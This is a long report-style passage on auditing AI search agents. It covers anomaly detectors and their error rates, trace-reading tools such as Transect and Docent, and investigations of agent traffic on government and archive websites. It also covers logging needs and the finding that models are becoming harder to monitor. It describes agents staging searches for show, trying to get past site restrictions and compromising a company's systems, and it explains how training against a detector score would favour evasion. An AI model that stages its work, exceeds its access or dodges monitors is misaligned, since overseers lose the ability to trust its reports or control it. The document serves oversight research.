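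Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) show in *FP-Agent* how easily a detector can pick up on the wrong difference. They had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. All seven agents completed all the tasks. From typing, scrolling and mouse movements alone, a classifier could tell the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. The classifier is useful to website operators who want to know who is visiting, but an overseer already knows the searcher is an agent and needs to know whether its search is odd or unfaithful.

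An overseer could reduce the false alarms by leaving out timing and query length, and by counting a batch of queries as one move. These changes wouldn't reduce the misses. An agent that already has the answer can run an orderly search that scores as well as any person's, and the Spotify runs that drew on prior knowledge were shorter than the others. If the detector flagged 5 percent of faithful searches but only 2 percent of unfaithful ones, 2 of its 497 flags would be right. The overseer would then find more unfaithful searches by checking the same number of searches at random.

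### What existing detectors have achieved

Researchers have built detectors for agent runs that go wrong in other ways. These give some idea of what error rates are realistic.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested three standard outlier methods on 1,000 normal agent plans and 836 that GPT-5 had spoiled by adding one to three wrong steps. In one spoiled plan, an agent that was supposed to change a phone plan also searched for new apps to download. The outlier methods flag whatever differs most from the usual pattern, much as a human baseline would. For two of them, fewer than half of the flags were right, about what random flagging would achieve on this mix. Advani blames these methods for averaging all the steps of a plan together, so that one bad step hardly showed. Advani's own model, which processes the steps in order and compares them with the task, did much better. However, it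 was less accurate on plans of 11 or more steps than on short ones, a drawback for judging long searches.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model on more than 60,000 trajectories, half of them flawed by errors, needless steps or a failure to stop. The trained model detected 82 percent of the flawed ones. Before this training, the same model detected 69 percent, and another small model detected only 28 percent. The trained model identified both the faulty step and what was wrong with it only 54 percent of the time.

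*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's behavior with its own past normal runs, from which the system learns which tools the agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. The paper tests the system on an agent that sends patients to the right hospital department and on one that files purchase requests. In some abnormal runs, the order of the calls was familiar but the content didn't make sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The system caught 149 of 150 such runs in one version of the hospital test.

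The table shows how these detectors would perform if 1 percent of runs were anomalous. The last two columns are calculated from the published results and the mix of runs in each test, assuming that TrajAD's figures describe the spoiled runs. Isolation Forest is the weakest of the three outlier methods, and the autoencoder is the strongest.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Flags that would be right |
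|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 70% | 78% | 1% |
| Autoencoder | 57% | 8% | 7% |
| Advani's model | 91% | 5% | 16% |
| TrajAD | 82% | 17% | 5% |
| TraceAegis, best result | 96% | 3% | 23% |

A detector of unfaithful searches would probably perform worse than these results suggest. Most of the anomalies were inserted deliberately, and a careful reader could find them in the record. Hospital triage also has only a few correct paths, whereas a search for Christopher Nolan's birthplace can succeed in hundreds of ways. A reader can see that a patient with foot pain is in the wrong department, but would see nothing wrong when an AI uses a biography to support an answer it already remembered.

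Patterns in ordinary runs are weaker evidence than these planted errors. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, labeled every step of 347 real agent runs as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. The only three-step pattern associated with significantly more failures was planning, exploring and planning again. An overseer who flagged all 42 runs with this pattern would catch only 7 of the 26 failed runs and wrongly flag 35 successful ones. There are also 64 possible three-step patterns, so one could easily reach this level of significance by chance.

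### Other things to compare a search with

If people in general are a poor reference for agents, an overseer could compare an agent with experts who do the same task with the same search tool. This removes differences that come from the task or the tool, and experts are a good guide to what a careful search should include. If every expert checks a company's debts in its official filings and the agent uses a blog, the overseer should ask why. But experts differ, so each task would need several of them, which makes the comparison expensive. Experts also often know the answer beforehand. A film historian who looks up Nolan's birthplace is only confirming what they already know, so their search would closely resemble a staged one.

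An agent's own past runs are much cheaper to collect, and they reflect its speed and costs. They help an overseer notice changes, such as a broken search tool or a web page that has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions. In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had tampered with the agent's sequence of steps. But if an agent has always staged its easy searches, comparing it with its past runs won't reveal the staging. The overseer would also need a new baseline after every update to the model.

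Comparing several models on the same question could reveal a habit that one agent has always had. Amani and colleagues' collection of chatbot conversations could be a starting point. But models have their own styles, and Deng found that larger models checked their work more often, so an odd search may only reflect which model ran it. Agreement between models isn't very reassuring either, since they can all answer where Nolan was born without searching and might all run the search just for show.

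An overseer could also calculate what a sensible searcher would do when facing the agent's actual search costs. If another search costs 1 cent and has a 2 percent chance of correcting the answer, it is worth running when a correction is worth more than 50 cents. An overseer using this baseline wouldn't penalize an agent for being fast or for reading a lot. Even a tidy staged search can look odd by this standard, because an agent already sure the answer is "London" gains almost nothing from three more queries. To recognize this, the overseer would have to know what the model knew beforehand. If the user wanted a source, at least one search would be sensible anyway.

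Some checks need no baseline, such as the counts of missing, duplicate and invalid searches in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. These checks are good for finding bad searches but can be misleading about faithfulness. An agent that answers from memory without searching fails the check for missing searches, although its record is honest about what it did, while an agent that runs three sensible queries only for show passes every check.

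### Inferring what the searcher was thinking

Transition matrices show what searchers do but not why. *Beyond the Click* tries to infer the reasons from logs of human activity. One language model gives each action one of six labels based on foraging theory. A second model challenges the labels and then, in a separate role, chooses the final label. One label, *PoorScent*, applies when a person sends a new query without clicking anything because no result looked promising. If this worked for agents, an overseer could check whether an agent reacts to poor results as a person would.

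The labels matched those of three human experts 92.4 percent of the time, but the researchers had tuned the system on the same 500 sessions. They then used the first half of each session to predict whether it would end in success. Adding the labels greatly improved the predictions, but the researchers defined success by the system's own labels, so the model was partly learning how the system assigns labels. They acknowledge that the labels are inferences and not measurements of anyone's mental state.

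The labels would also need new rules for agents. In the Joker example, the agent read Nolan's name in the list of results and sent its next query without opening anything. In a log that omits the results, this successful search looks exactly like *PoorScent*. An agent that gets whole paragraphs from its search tool never clicks, so many of its successful searches would get this label.

*Free-Energy-Driven LLM Agent for Modeling Information Exploration in Web Media* takes an approach that might be more useful for spotting staged searches. It models people browsing a simulated social network as having beliefs that change as they read. The researchers tried 840 combinations of a starting belief and a learning rate to find those that made people's recorded actions most likely. The inferred beliefs matched people's own reports of their initial opinions better than an earlier model's did.

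An overseer could try the same thing with an agent. One version of the model would start out not knowing where Nolan was born, and the other would believe he was born in London. The overseer would then calculate how likely each version was to produce the recorded search. Dividing one probability by the other also gives a likelihood ratio, but it relies on a theory of how beliefs affect searching instead of labeled examples. This would work best on searches where the two versions behave differently, for instance if the agent opened a page about London before any result had mentioned the city. If both versions would send the same three queries, the ratio is 1 and the overseer learns nothing about which belief the agent started with.

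### Agents that imitate people

A human baseline also becomes less useful as agents get better at searching like people. Researchers already build such agents because simulated users are a cheap way to test search engines. *Generative Agents Navigating Digital Libraries* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2024) describes Agent4DL, which imitates people searching academic libraries. Each simulated person has research interests and habits taken from real logs, and a memory that includes feelings such as frustration.

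The words in the Agent4DL simulator's queries overlapped with those in real people's queries by an average of 87 percent. The simulator matched people's decisions about what to click 78 percent of the time and their decisions about whether to stop 84 percent of the time. But it identified only 40 percent of the points where people actually stopped, while a simple rule based on frustration and satisfaction identified 52 percent.

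Other simulators also don't yet fully match how people search. In *UXSim* (2026), a simulator wrote queries closer in meaning to people's than GPT-4o alone did, and GPT-4o was not very good at predicting clicks. *SimEval-IR* (2026) measures how realistic simulated sessions are. It includes a simple formula that mimics how a language model might search, by looking further down the results and writing wordy follow-up queries. A classifier scored 0.80 and 0.90 at telling the formula's sessions from those in two sets of real searches, where 0.5 would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

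Training can narrow the gap. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) reports that earlier researchers couldn't reproduce real shoppers' behavior by prompting alone, and that newer projects use reinforcement learning. One of these, *Shop-R1* (2025), rewards a model for predicting what real shoppers did and why, which made the model's actions match people's exactly much more often.

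The same method could undermine a detector. Suppose a developer subtracts the anomaly score from a search agent's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - \lambda S$$

Training agents to lower $S$ would favor staged searches over real ones. An agent that remembers "London" can take the most human-looking path and still be right, while one that needs its search results has to follow them, even into loops and dead ends that raise $S$. Developers could also train on $S$ by accident, for example by removing flagged searches from their training data because they look messy. To keep $S$ useful as evidence, they would have to keep it out of training altogether.

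### A baseline that won't stay still

People's own searching is also changing. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that people who use generative AI are moving from foraging to farming. Foragers go from source to source collecting what is there, while farmers plant a prompt and shape the output by asking for more detail, cutting what is irrelevant and removing invented citations. Farmers put their effort into directing the system instead of moving between sources, so the older models' account of effort no longer applies in the same way.

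They cite several studies in which people's prompts were longer and more conversational than their search queries, and more often phrased as instructions. Their larger claim, that farming will increasingly replace foraging, is a hypothesis in a perspectives paper, and they expect the two to coexist. But even a partial shift would make old baselines misleading. If people now give their easy questions to a chatbot, for instance, the searches they still do themselves will be harder and longer on average than those in a log from 2006. The long queries that make agents look odd today may also become normal for people.

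Collecting a new baseline is harder than it used to be because many website visitors are now agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary (2026) found that two classifiers trained to separate humans from bots labeled 39 and 35 percent of AI agents as human. Adding a separate category for agents eliminated the error. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's bot-detection service caught only one of their seven agents. A researcher who collects "human" searches from a current log could therefore be comparing agents partly with other agents. To avoid this, the researcher could record recruited people searching, or filter out agents using typing and mouse movements, which a log of queries and clicks doesn't include.

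## How do auditors read long agent records, and what have they found?

Even a perfect detector would only tell an overseer which records to read. Auditors now use language models for much of this reading, which is fast but involves many choices that can change the result. They have learned a lot this way about what agents did, but less about why. When they did find an explanation, it was usually by recognizing the agent's task or by comparing the agent with another agent rather than with a person.

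### The reading problem

The Joker search takes a minute to read, but the record of a long agent run can fill hundreds of pages. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call everything that evaluators can reliably see or infer about an agent the *observability envelope*, and they argue that it is shrinking. A final score doesn't show abandoned strategies or recoveries, and few people have both the expertise and the time to read the whole record. Long runs are also too expensive to repeat often, and it's hard to tell whether the model or the software around it caused a particular behavior.

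An auditor can have another language model read a long record, but has to choose the judge model, its instructions, the unit it labels (such as a single tool call or a whole stretch of work) and the way to count the labels. Three judge models, four sets of instructions, three units and two ways of counting give 72 possible analyses. An auditor who tries several and reports the most striking one may have found a pattern that most of the others wouldn't show.

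Suppose an agent has read one biography of Christopher Nolan and opens a second. The judge labels this "checking" or "repeating" depending on its instructions, so the same behavior can make the agent look careful or stuck. The judge also produces more text for someone to read, and its mistakes can be hard to spot.

### How Transect works

Transect is an open-source package that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, published in October 2026. Analysts still have to make these choices, but Transect stores the labels, definitions and judging settings they used so that others can inspect them.

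1. The analyst writes a configuration for a whole family of similar tasks. It defines the activities that the judge can choose from. The judge can't invent new labels, but it can answer "none of the above". If the analyst wants to compare runs, the vocabulary should be fixed before the analysis starts.
2. Transect converts the log into numbered turns, one for each output of the model. The numbers give the order of events, not the time between them.
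3. The analyst selects which attempts at the task to read. By default, Transect takes the earliest successful attempt, so an auditor who is looking for failures has to change this setting.
4. *Structural scanners* extract facts that are already in the log, such as token counts and messages from a human operator. *Judged scanners* ask a language model to label what the agent was doing.
5. Transect saves the results in tables and puts them on one timeline, where a reader can follow any label back to the turns it came from.

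The links back to the record matter most to an overseer, who can use them to check a surprising label by reading a few turns instead of a few hundred pages.

A judge may also label the same turn differently on different occasions, so Transect can ask it several times. Five answers make ten pairs, and the disagreement score is the share of pairs that don't match. If $n_\ell$ of the five answers give label $\ell$, the score is

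$$d = 1 - \frac{\sum_\ell \binom{n_\ell}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}}$$

If four answers are "checking" and one is "repeating", six of the ten pairs match and $d$ is 0.4.

A low score means the label is repeatable, but it may still be wrong. For example, if an agent already knew that Nolan was born in London, a judge would probably still label its third query "looking up the birthplace" all five times.

### A run of almost 13 million tokens

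Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on an agent that had to write a machine learning paper. The agent's brief was based on an unpublished paper by human researchers about how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a change in incoming data makes a classifier less accurate. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, launched sub-agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them from the sub-agents.

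The judge gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs one of ten research labels, or "Other". In the resulting timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch setting up tools and permissions, then did much of its early reading of the literature. It then alternated between building tests, running them and trying to prove its method wrong. It spent the last part drafting and reviewing the manuscript.

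Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting" and 27 for "Evidence interpretation". In both cases the agent had already proposed its detector and was planning to have a sub-agent derive theoretical results about it. A second set of labels, specific to this task, shows a similar pattern, with about 22,000 tokens spent on coming up with solutions and 10.7 million on writing and reviewing the manuscript.

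This suggests that the agent never had a sustained stage of generating hypotheses, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilditch and colleagues point out that each output gets only one label, so the judge may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although the sub-agents generated most of the text. Both sets of labels came from the same judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which was also the model under study. It gave the same research label all five times for 82 percent of outputs, but one model can make the same mistake five times.

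The timeline also makes it easy to see connections that may not be there, such as the operator steering the agent into new phases of work. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, or 32 percent. The judge divided the run into 129 phases, so a new one began at about 22 percent of outputs. If the phases were evenly spread, one would begin within three steps of a random point about half the time ($1 - 0.78^3 \approx 0.53$). Changes of phase were therefore, if anything, rarer than usual after a message. Most of the messages came during the operational phases, such as the long stretch of setup. Pilditch and colleagues present these figures as co-occurrences, not effects.

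The most relevant finding for search is that the agent's citation sub-agents used much of their roughly 5 million tokens while the agent was drafting and reviewing the manuscript. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the literature search mainly served to polish and support the paper, not to find new directions. This would resemble post-rationalization on the scale of a whole paper, though people also add references late. The researchers confirmed 20 of the agent's 46 references in at least one bibliographic registry and found matching titles for 8 more, which left 18 unconfirmed, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but someone has to check each one.

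Transect also found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the manuscript folder. As with query terms that match earlier results, opening a file doesn't show that the agent used what was in it.

### Stages of human information seeking

Information scientists divided searches into phases long before there were agents. The best-known model, by Carol Kuhlthau, has six stages. She began by studying high school students writing research papers and published a widely cited account in 1991. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to match her stages to the labels in the Transect demonstration.

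| Kuhlthau's stage | What the person does | Closest label for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Realizes that they need information | None |
| Selection | Chooses a general topic | None |
| Exploration | Reads around the topic, often with growing confusion | Literature grounding |
| Formulation | Settles on a focus | Hypothesising |
| Collection | Gathers material on that focus | Literature grounding |
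| Presentation | Finishes searching and uses what they found | Writing up |

Formulation is the turning point in this model because people become less uncertain once they have a focus and know better what to look for. An overseer who compared the agent with Kuhlthau's students would therefore have noticed the two "Hypothesising" labels and wondered why the agent did so much of its searching for sources while writing.

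But the comparison wouldn't explain either finding. The brief had already given the agent its problem, the methods it had to beat and the kind of test its own method had to pass. A student with such a detailed assignment might spend little time finding a focus, too. The agent may also have preferred tasks it could finish, the software may have supported scientific work poorly, or some of the agent's thinking may not appear in the record. Pilditch and colleagues say Transect can't distinguish these last three explanations, and they suggest changing the setup and comparing repeated runs.

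Kuhlthau's stages are also hard to identify from a log because they describe thoughts and feelings as well as actions. Kuhlthau learned about these from journals and interviews. An agent's nearest equivalent to those sources is its visible reasoning, which may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

David Ellis's model, from 1989, is easier to apply because it is mostly about actions. Ellis interviewed social scientists and identified six features of their information seeking:

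- starting, or finding the first sources;
- chaining, or following references from one source to another;
- browsing in a promising area;
- differentiating, or using differences between sources, such as their quality, to filter them;
- monitoring, or keeping up with new work;
- extracting, or going through a source for useful material.

Later research with physicists and chemists added two features, verifying and ending. Ellis didn't claim that the features come in a fixed order, although people often call his model a stage model.

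Several of these features leave traces. In the Transect demonstration, the works cited in the human paper cited one another more than the works cited in the agent's paper did. Chaining would produce this pattern, but so would researchers who already knew the field and hardly needed to search. An overseer could define Ellis's features as labels in Transect and look for them directly. Most of the labels in the demonstration would be little use for an ordinary search because they cover activities such as debugging and designing experiments.

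### What Docent adds

Docent is a tool from Transluce, an independent nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Like Transect, it uses language models to read agent records. Its users explore many records interactively and can follow up on whatever they find, so it is probably better for finding a problem nobody expected. Transect users apply a fixed set of questions to each run, which makes it easier to repeat the same analysis on other runs.

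Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents carry out complex tasks by typing commands. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points, and it was 11.4 when Transluce reran the test. The team used Docent to compare one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same task. The test has a time limit that its instructions never mentioned. In under an hour, the team found that GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49 percent of runs, compared with 29 percent for the older model.

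On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher. That doesn't prove it would score higher with unlimited time, because excluding timeouts also excludes the tasks that take longest. Still, the time limit is a much better explanation than a general loss of ability.

The same problem could affect a search agent, although these weren't search tasks. A searcher who doesn't know about a deadline can't consider it when deciding whether to stay with a source. A comparison with people might have flagged the long runs, but it would have been misleading if the people had known about the deadline.

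### Two hundred thousand requests for school statistics

Auditors who use Transect or Docent start with a record from someone who ran the agent. Transluce and its collaborators have also investigated agents from only the traces those agents left on public websites.

On June 17, 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests for school statistics to a US Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found the requests in data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive the agents used to retrieve the pages. The agents also tried and failed to get past a restriction on the site. The department said it had observed no impact on its services.

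The investigators could see the addresses the agents requested, which contained codes for a school year, a statistic and a state. The codes matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of web search tasks from Google. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues therefore inferred that the agents were being graded on finding obscure facts, and that nobody had given them a hacking task. The match is specific enough to make this convincing, but without the agents' reasoning, the investigators couldn't determine the purpose of some requests with unusual state codes.

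A total of 200,000 requests would stand out in any comparison with human search, but it shows little about how any one agent searched. The benchmark question explained the traffic. It needs about eight numbers, two for each state, so the requests could have come from 25,000 runs that made eight requests each. They could also have come from a few agents that were hopelessly lost. The agents often tried the year codes one after another, which a person might also do on a site that didn't explain them. A human baseline describes a single search, and these records don't show where one search ended and the next began.

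### Old newspapers and a jazz recording

Two smaller cases come from volunteer reports in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. In the first, from October 14, 2026, a person or an agent was searching five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. The volunteer inferred that this might be a new kind of task for agents. The model and the operator are unknown.

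A person researching family history might well search five newspaper archives, so comparing queries alone could easily have found nothing odd. The route stands out because people don't normally read old newspapers through a security scanner, but baselines built from human query logs don't include the route. An overseer who noticed it still wouldn't know who wanted the newspapers or why.

The second case, from October 4, involved a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. Two workflows used public web services to analyze it for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. One workflow split its code across 42 web addresses. Again, the model and operator are unknown.

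A comparison with a human baseline would certainly have flagged this, since a person would listen to the recording or look for something written about it. But foraging models assume that the information already exists and the searcher has to find it, so they are of little use for a searcher that produces the information by analyzing sound. The exam question explains the purpose of the work, but not why the code was in 42 pieces. If the answer came from the analysis, the search was also faithful, even though it looked odd.

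### Why the operator often stays unknown

A public archive or scanning service may record which page someone requested and when, but not who was behind the request, so investigators have to rely on patterns. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, linked some of the traffic on that service to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. Both sets of activity had similar targets, tactics and timing, and use of one technique on urlquery.net fell sharply on the same day as the confirmed group's activity.

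This is good evidence about the traffic as a whole, but it is weaker for a single request. Cable and colleagues have stronger evidence of agent activity from March 6, 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods as simpler ones failed. They are less sure about some less sophisticated requests from November 2025 for theme park and Thai government data. They also don't confidently attribute to OpenAI 899 requests to Canada's national archives, although the tactics and timing were similar to those of activity they do attribute to it. The agents there were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and some of their requests were attempts to get past the site's restrictions. The public records are also incomplete, since users of urlquery.net can make private scans.

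An agent's own statements may not identify its operator. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a separate volunteer investigation, studied agents that were answering questions about places in China and traced their code to the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, which is Anthropic's model, but the investigators concluded that the agents were probably mistaken. A label inside a request is also only a clue, because anyone can write one. More than 10,000 of the requests for school statistics contained a tag beginning with "oai", which may stand for OpenAI. The DeepSearchQA benchmark doesn't identify the operator either, because anyone can download it.

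A human baseline could at most suggest that the searcher wasn't a person. Investigators would need the operator's logs to find out whose agent it was and what it had been told to do, and in the newspaper and Garner cases they don't know whom to ask.

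## What must be recorded for an agent's search to be auditable?

The investigators had to guess at the purpose of the newspaper searches because they had only the records that a public website happened to keep. An operator can spare auditors most of this guesswork by recording an agent's search as it happens. Current commercial search tools give developers most queries and page addresses but little of the text that the model read, so a developer who wants an auditable search usually has to save the pages separately.

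### The minimum record

Pezzuti and colleagues require the records in their dataset to let an auditor link each query to its question, results and answer, put all the actions in order, find everything the agent produced or received, and rely on the data being unaltered. The table breaks down these four requirements for a search like the one for Nolan's birthplace, given a record that already includes the user's messages, the agent's instructions and the final answer.

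| What to record | What an auditor can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Exact queries, with times | Whether the agent had seen a result before it sent the next query |
| Results as returned, including errors | Whether the agent passed over a better link, or never got one |
| Pages as the model read them | Whether the model received the sentence that mentions London |
| Tool settings | Whether the agent chose a poor source or couldn't reach a better one |
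| Sub-agents' searches | Whether a claim that a sub-agent reported has a source |
| Summaries that replaced earlier text | Whether an error came from a page or from the agent's notes |
| Model version | Whether a rerun tests the same agent |
| Links from claims to passages | Which sentence supports "London", without rereading every page |

Clock times matter most when an agent sends several queries at once, because a numbered list makes it look as if the agent chose each query after seeing the previous results. Pezzuti and colleagues numbered the steps of each search but didn't store clock times. Step numbers were enough because their agents ran one search per step. For a batch, recording times for both the queries and the results would show that the agent sent every query before any results came back.

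The log should record errors separately from empty results. According to *Web search tool*, in Anthropic's current developer documentation, a search that finds nothing returns an empty list, while a search that fails, for instance because the agent has sent too many requests, returns an error code. If a log stores both as "no results", an auditor can't tell whether the agent searched and found nothing or was unable to search.

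An agent often reads only part of a web page. Pezzuti and colleagues gave their agents three documents per query and cut each one off after 512 tokens. An auditor who looked up the full document might find the answer in the last paragraph and wrongly conclude that the agent had seen it. In newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool, Claude can also write code to filter the results, and only the code's output enters its context. The record then has to include the original results, the code and the filtered text. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether Claude read a passage and ignored it or filtered it out beforehand.

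An agent's search settings can explain choices that look careless. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool says developers can limit a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100, and one of its sample requests blocks Wikipedia. An agent with that setting might cite a fan site for Nolan's birthplace because it couldn't reach Wikipedia.

Summaries are easy to overlook when deciding what to record. When a long search fills the context window, some systems replace the older text with notes that the agent then works from. Suppose a biography mentions that Nolan studied in London, and the agent's notes shorten this to "Nolan: from London". If the agent then answers that Nolan is from London, the notes will appear to support it. An auditor needs both the biography and the notes to see that the mistake came from the summary.

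Sub-agents' work can make up most of a record, as it did in the Transect demonstration. If a sub-agent reports that Nolan was born in London, the main agent's log contains the claim but no search that could have produced it.

### What is lost when only the cited pages survive

In the Joker example, the agent sent three queries, received three lists of results and opened two pages. If the operator keeps only the cited pages, the record contains just the answer and the biography of Nolan. The biography shows that Nolan was born in London, but not that he directed the right film. The agent found the director's name in a list of results and never opened a page that confirmed it, so keeping both opened pages would still leave that claim unsupported.

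Suppose the agent had confused two films and settled on the 1989 *Batman*, in which Jack Nicholson played the Joker. It would have answered "Burbank" and cited a biography of the film's director, Tim Burton, which correctly gives Burbank as his birthplace. An auditor with the complete record could find the mistake in a minute by noticing that the agent had opened the article on the wrong film. With only the cited page, the auditor would have to work out the director independently, which is easy for a famous film but could take as long as the original search for an obscure question.

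If only the cited pages are recorded, an auditor also can't see evidence against the answer that the agent found but left out. For example, if the agent had opened a second biography that named a different city and didn't mention it in the answer, the cited pages would not show the disagreement. The auditor couldn't measure how many new documents each search returned or trace where the query terms came from, either.

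### Replaying a search

An auditor can replay a search by sending the queries again, which can recover the evidence the agent saw. The auditor can also run the agent again to test whether that evidence affected the answer.

The evidence is easy to recover when the agent searched a fixed collection of documents. Pezzuti and colleagues saved storage by logging only an identifier for each document, since anyone can look up the text in the same collection. *Agentic Search in the Wild* sent the logged queries again, which works if the collection and the ranking software stay the same. The record should therefore include the version of each.

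The operator has to save the text when the agent reads it, because web sources change. A month later, the same query may return different pages, and someone may have edited the pages the agent read. OpenAI's tool also draws on live feeds for sports, weather and finance, and reopening a feed won't show the share price that the agent saw on a particular morning. A public web archive may have a copy of a page, but often from a different day.

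OpenAI's tool also has a setting that limits the agent to cached or indexed pages instead of the live web. The setting doesn't give an auditor a permanent copy of those pages. The developer can turn it on or off but can't choose a date, so a later replay could use a newer version of a page.

An auditor needs the same model to run the agent again. Pezzuti and colleagues chose open models partly because companies update commercial agents without documenting the changes, or remove them. After a company retires a model, an auditor has only the saved record to examine.

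Even when the model is available, the search tool can prevent the most useful test, which is to change "London" to "Leeds" in the pages and see whether the answer changes too. Anthropic encrypts the text of search results. A developer can send the encrypted text back to continue the conversation but can't read it, and the request fails if anyone has altered it. To test whether Claude's answer depended on the pages, a developer would have to supply saved pages through their own search tool, which would test the same model in a slightly different system.

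### What current products show

The table compares what the two companies' search tools return to a developer, according to their documentation. Users of the companies' chatbots see what the app displays, which may be less.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Usually | Yes |
| Pages the agent didn't cite | A full list of addresses, on request | Addresses and titles |
| Text of the results | An optional results field, described for images | Encrypted |
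| Citations | Address, title and place in the answer | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the page |
| Reasoning | A summary, or the full reasoning encrypted | A summary, which many models leave out by default |

According to OpenAI's documentation, the record of a search "usually (but not always)" includes its queries. The search tool also records when the agent opens a page or searches for a phrase within one. According to *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide to its models for long research tasks, the output of those models also lists any code they ran and any calls to outside services. An auditor needs these records because an agent can get facts from a calculation or a database as well as from a web page. But a developer who uses OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can't get a full list of sources.

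The 150-character excerpts that Anthropic provides can be too short to check even a simple claim. In the documentation's sample response, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt gives the date but cuts off partway through a list of Shannon's professions, without mentioning Petoskey. The full article may well name the town, but a developer would have to open it to check.

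Developers can also discard part of the record. When Claude filters search results with code, an optional setting removes the searches and their results from the response. Anthropic offers it for applications that don't need the raw results, and says it doesn't reduce token use. A developer who may need an audit has a good reason to leave it off.

The companies reveal less about reasoning than about searches. Anthropic explains that developers now see a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw text. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI also offers a summary in place of the raw text. A developer can request the reasoning itself so that the model can continue from it in a later request, but OpenAI returns it encrypted.

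A summary may omit the line an auditor needs. If a model writes "I already know this is London, so I just need a page to cite", a summary could turn this into "looking for a source on Nolan's birthplace". The summary would be accurate, but the auditor would not know that the model had already settled on an answer and was searching only for a citation.

When OpenAI began hiding its models' raw reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. The developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want others to train models on the reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he objected that developers would no longer be able to see how a model had handled their instructions. But a company can keep its models' reasoning from competitors and still show it to auditors. After OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems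 in July 2026, OpenAI gave raw reasoning to METR, an independent evaluator.

### Carnot

An auditor reads the record after the search is over, when the user may already have relied on a wrong answer. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about files the user has uploaded, such as product reviews or invoices, and lets the user inspect and correct the work while it is under way.

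Carnot turns the question into a plan of separate operations, such as finding certain files, filtering them or extracting a figure. It then pauses so the user can object to the plan before paying for any of the work. Each operation gets its own cell in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code with its results. The user can read a short description of the operation, the code or instructions behind it, or its input and output data.

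Russo and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to know what customers complain about most. After running the first few operations, the analyst sees that the filter for complaints uses only the star ratings, not the text of the reviews. The analyst corrects the filter's instructions, and Carnot continues without repeating the earlier steps. If the system had shown only the final answer, the analyst might never have noticed that the filter had left anything out.

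The inputs and outputs also let an auditor run the causal tests without repeating the whole search. The auditor could change one fact in an operation's input, rerun that operation and see whether its output changes. Carnot doesn't remove the need for such tests, because a language model still performs many of the operations and could draw on its memory while doing so.

The design would be harder to apply to an open-ended web search. The agent in the Joker example couldn't have planned its search for Nolan until it had found his name, so the user would have had to approve a vague plan or keep approving new ones. If Carnot's user edits an operation, an auditor needs both the original and the edited version, because the final notebook alone would make the agent look more careful than it was. Russo and colleagues present Carnot as a demonstration and don't claim to have measured whether its users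 catch more errors.

### AI systems are becoming harder to monitor

An overseer must be able to interpret the record, however complete it is. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well an overseer can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it works as intended. One AI agent now typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

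In tests of leading models before their release, the institute has tracked the properties that make this kind of review possible. Many of them are weakening, some faster than expected, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main ones:

- Models can solve harder problems than before without writing out their reasoning.
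- Recent models are better at following instructions about what to leave out of their written reasoning.
- In a simulated test, monitors that saw only a model's actions missed more unauthorized ones by recent models than by earlier ones.
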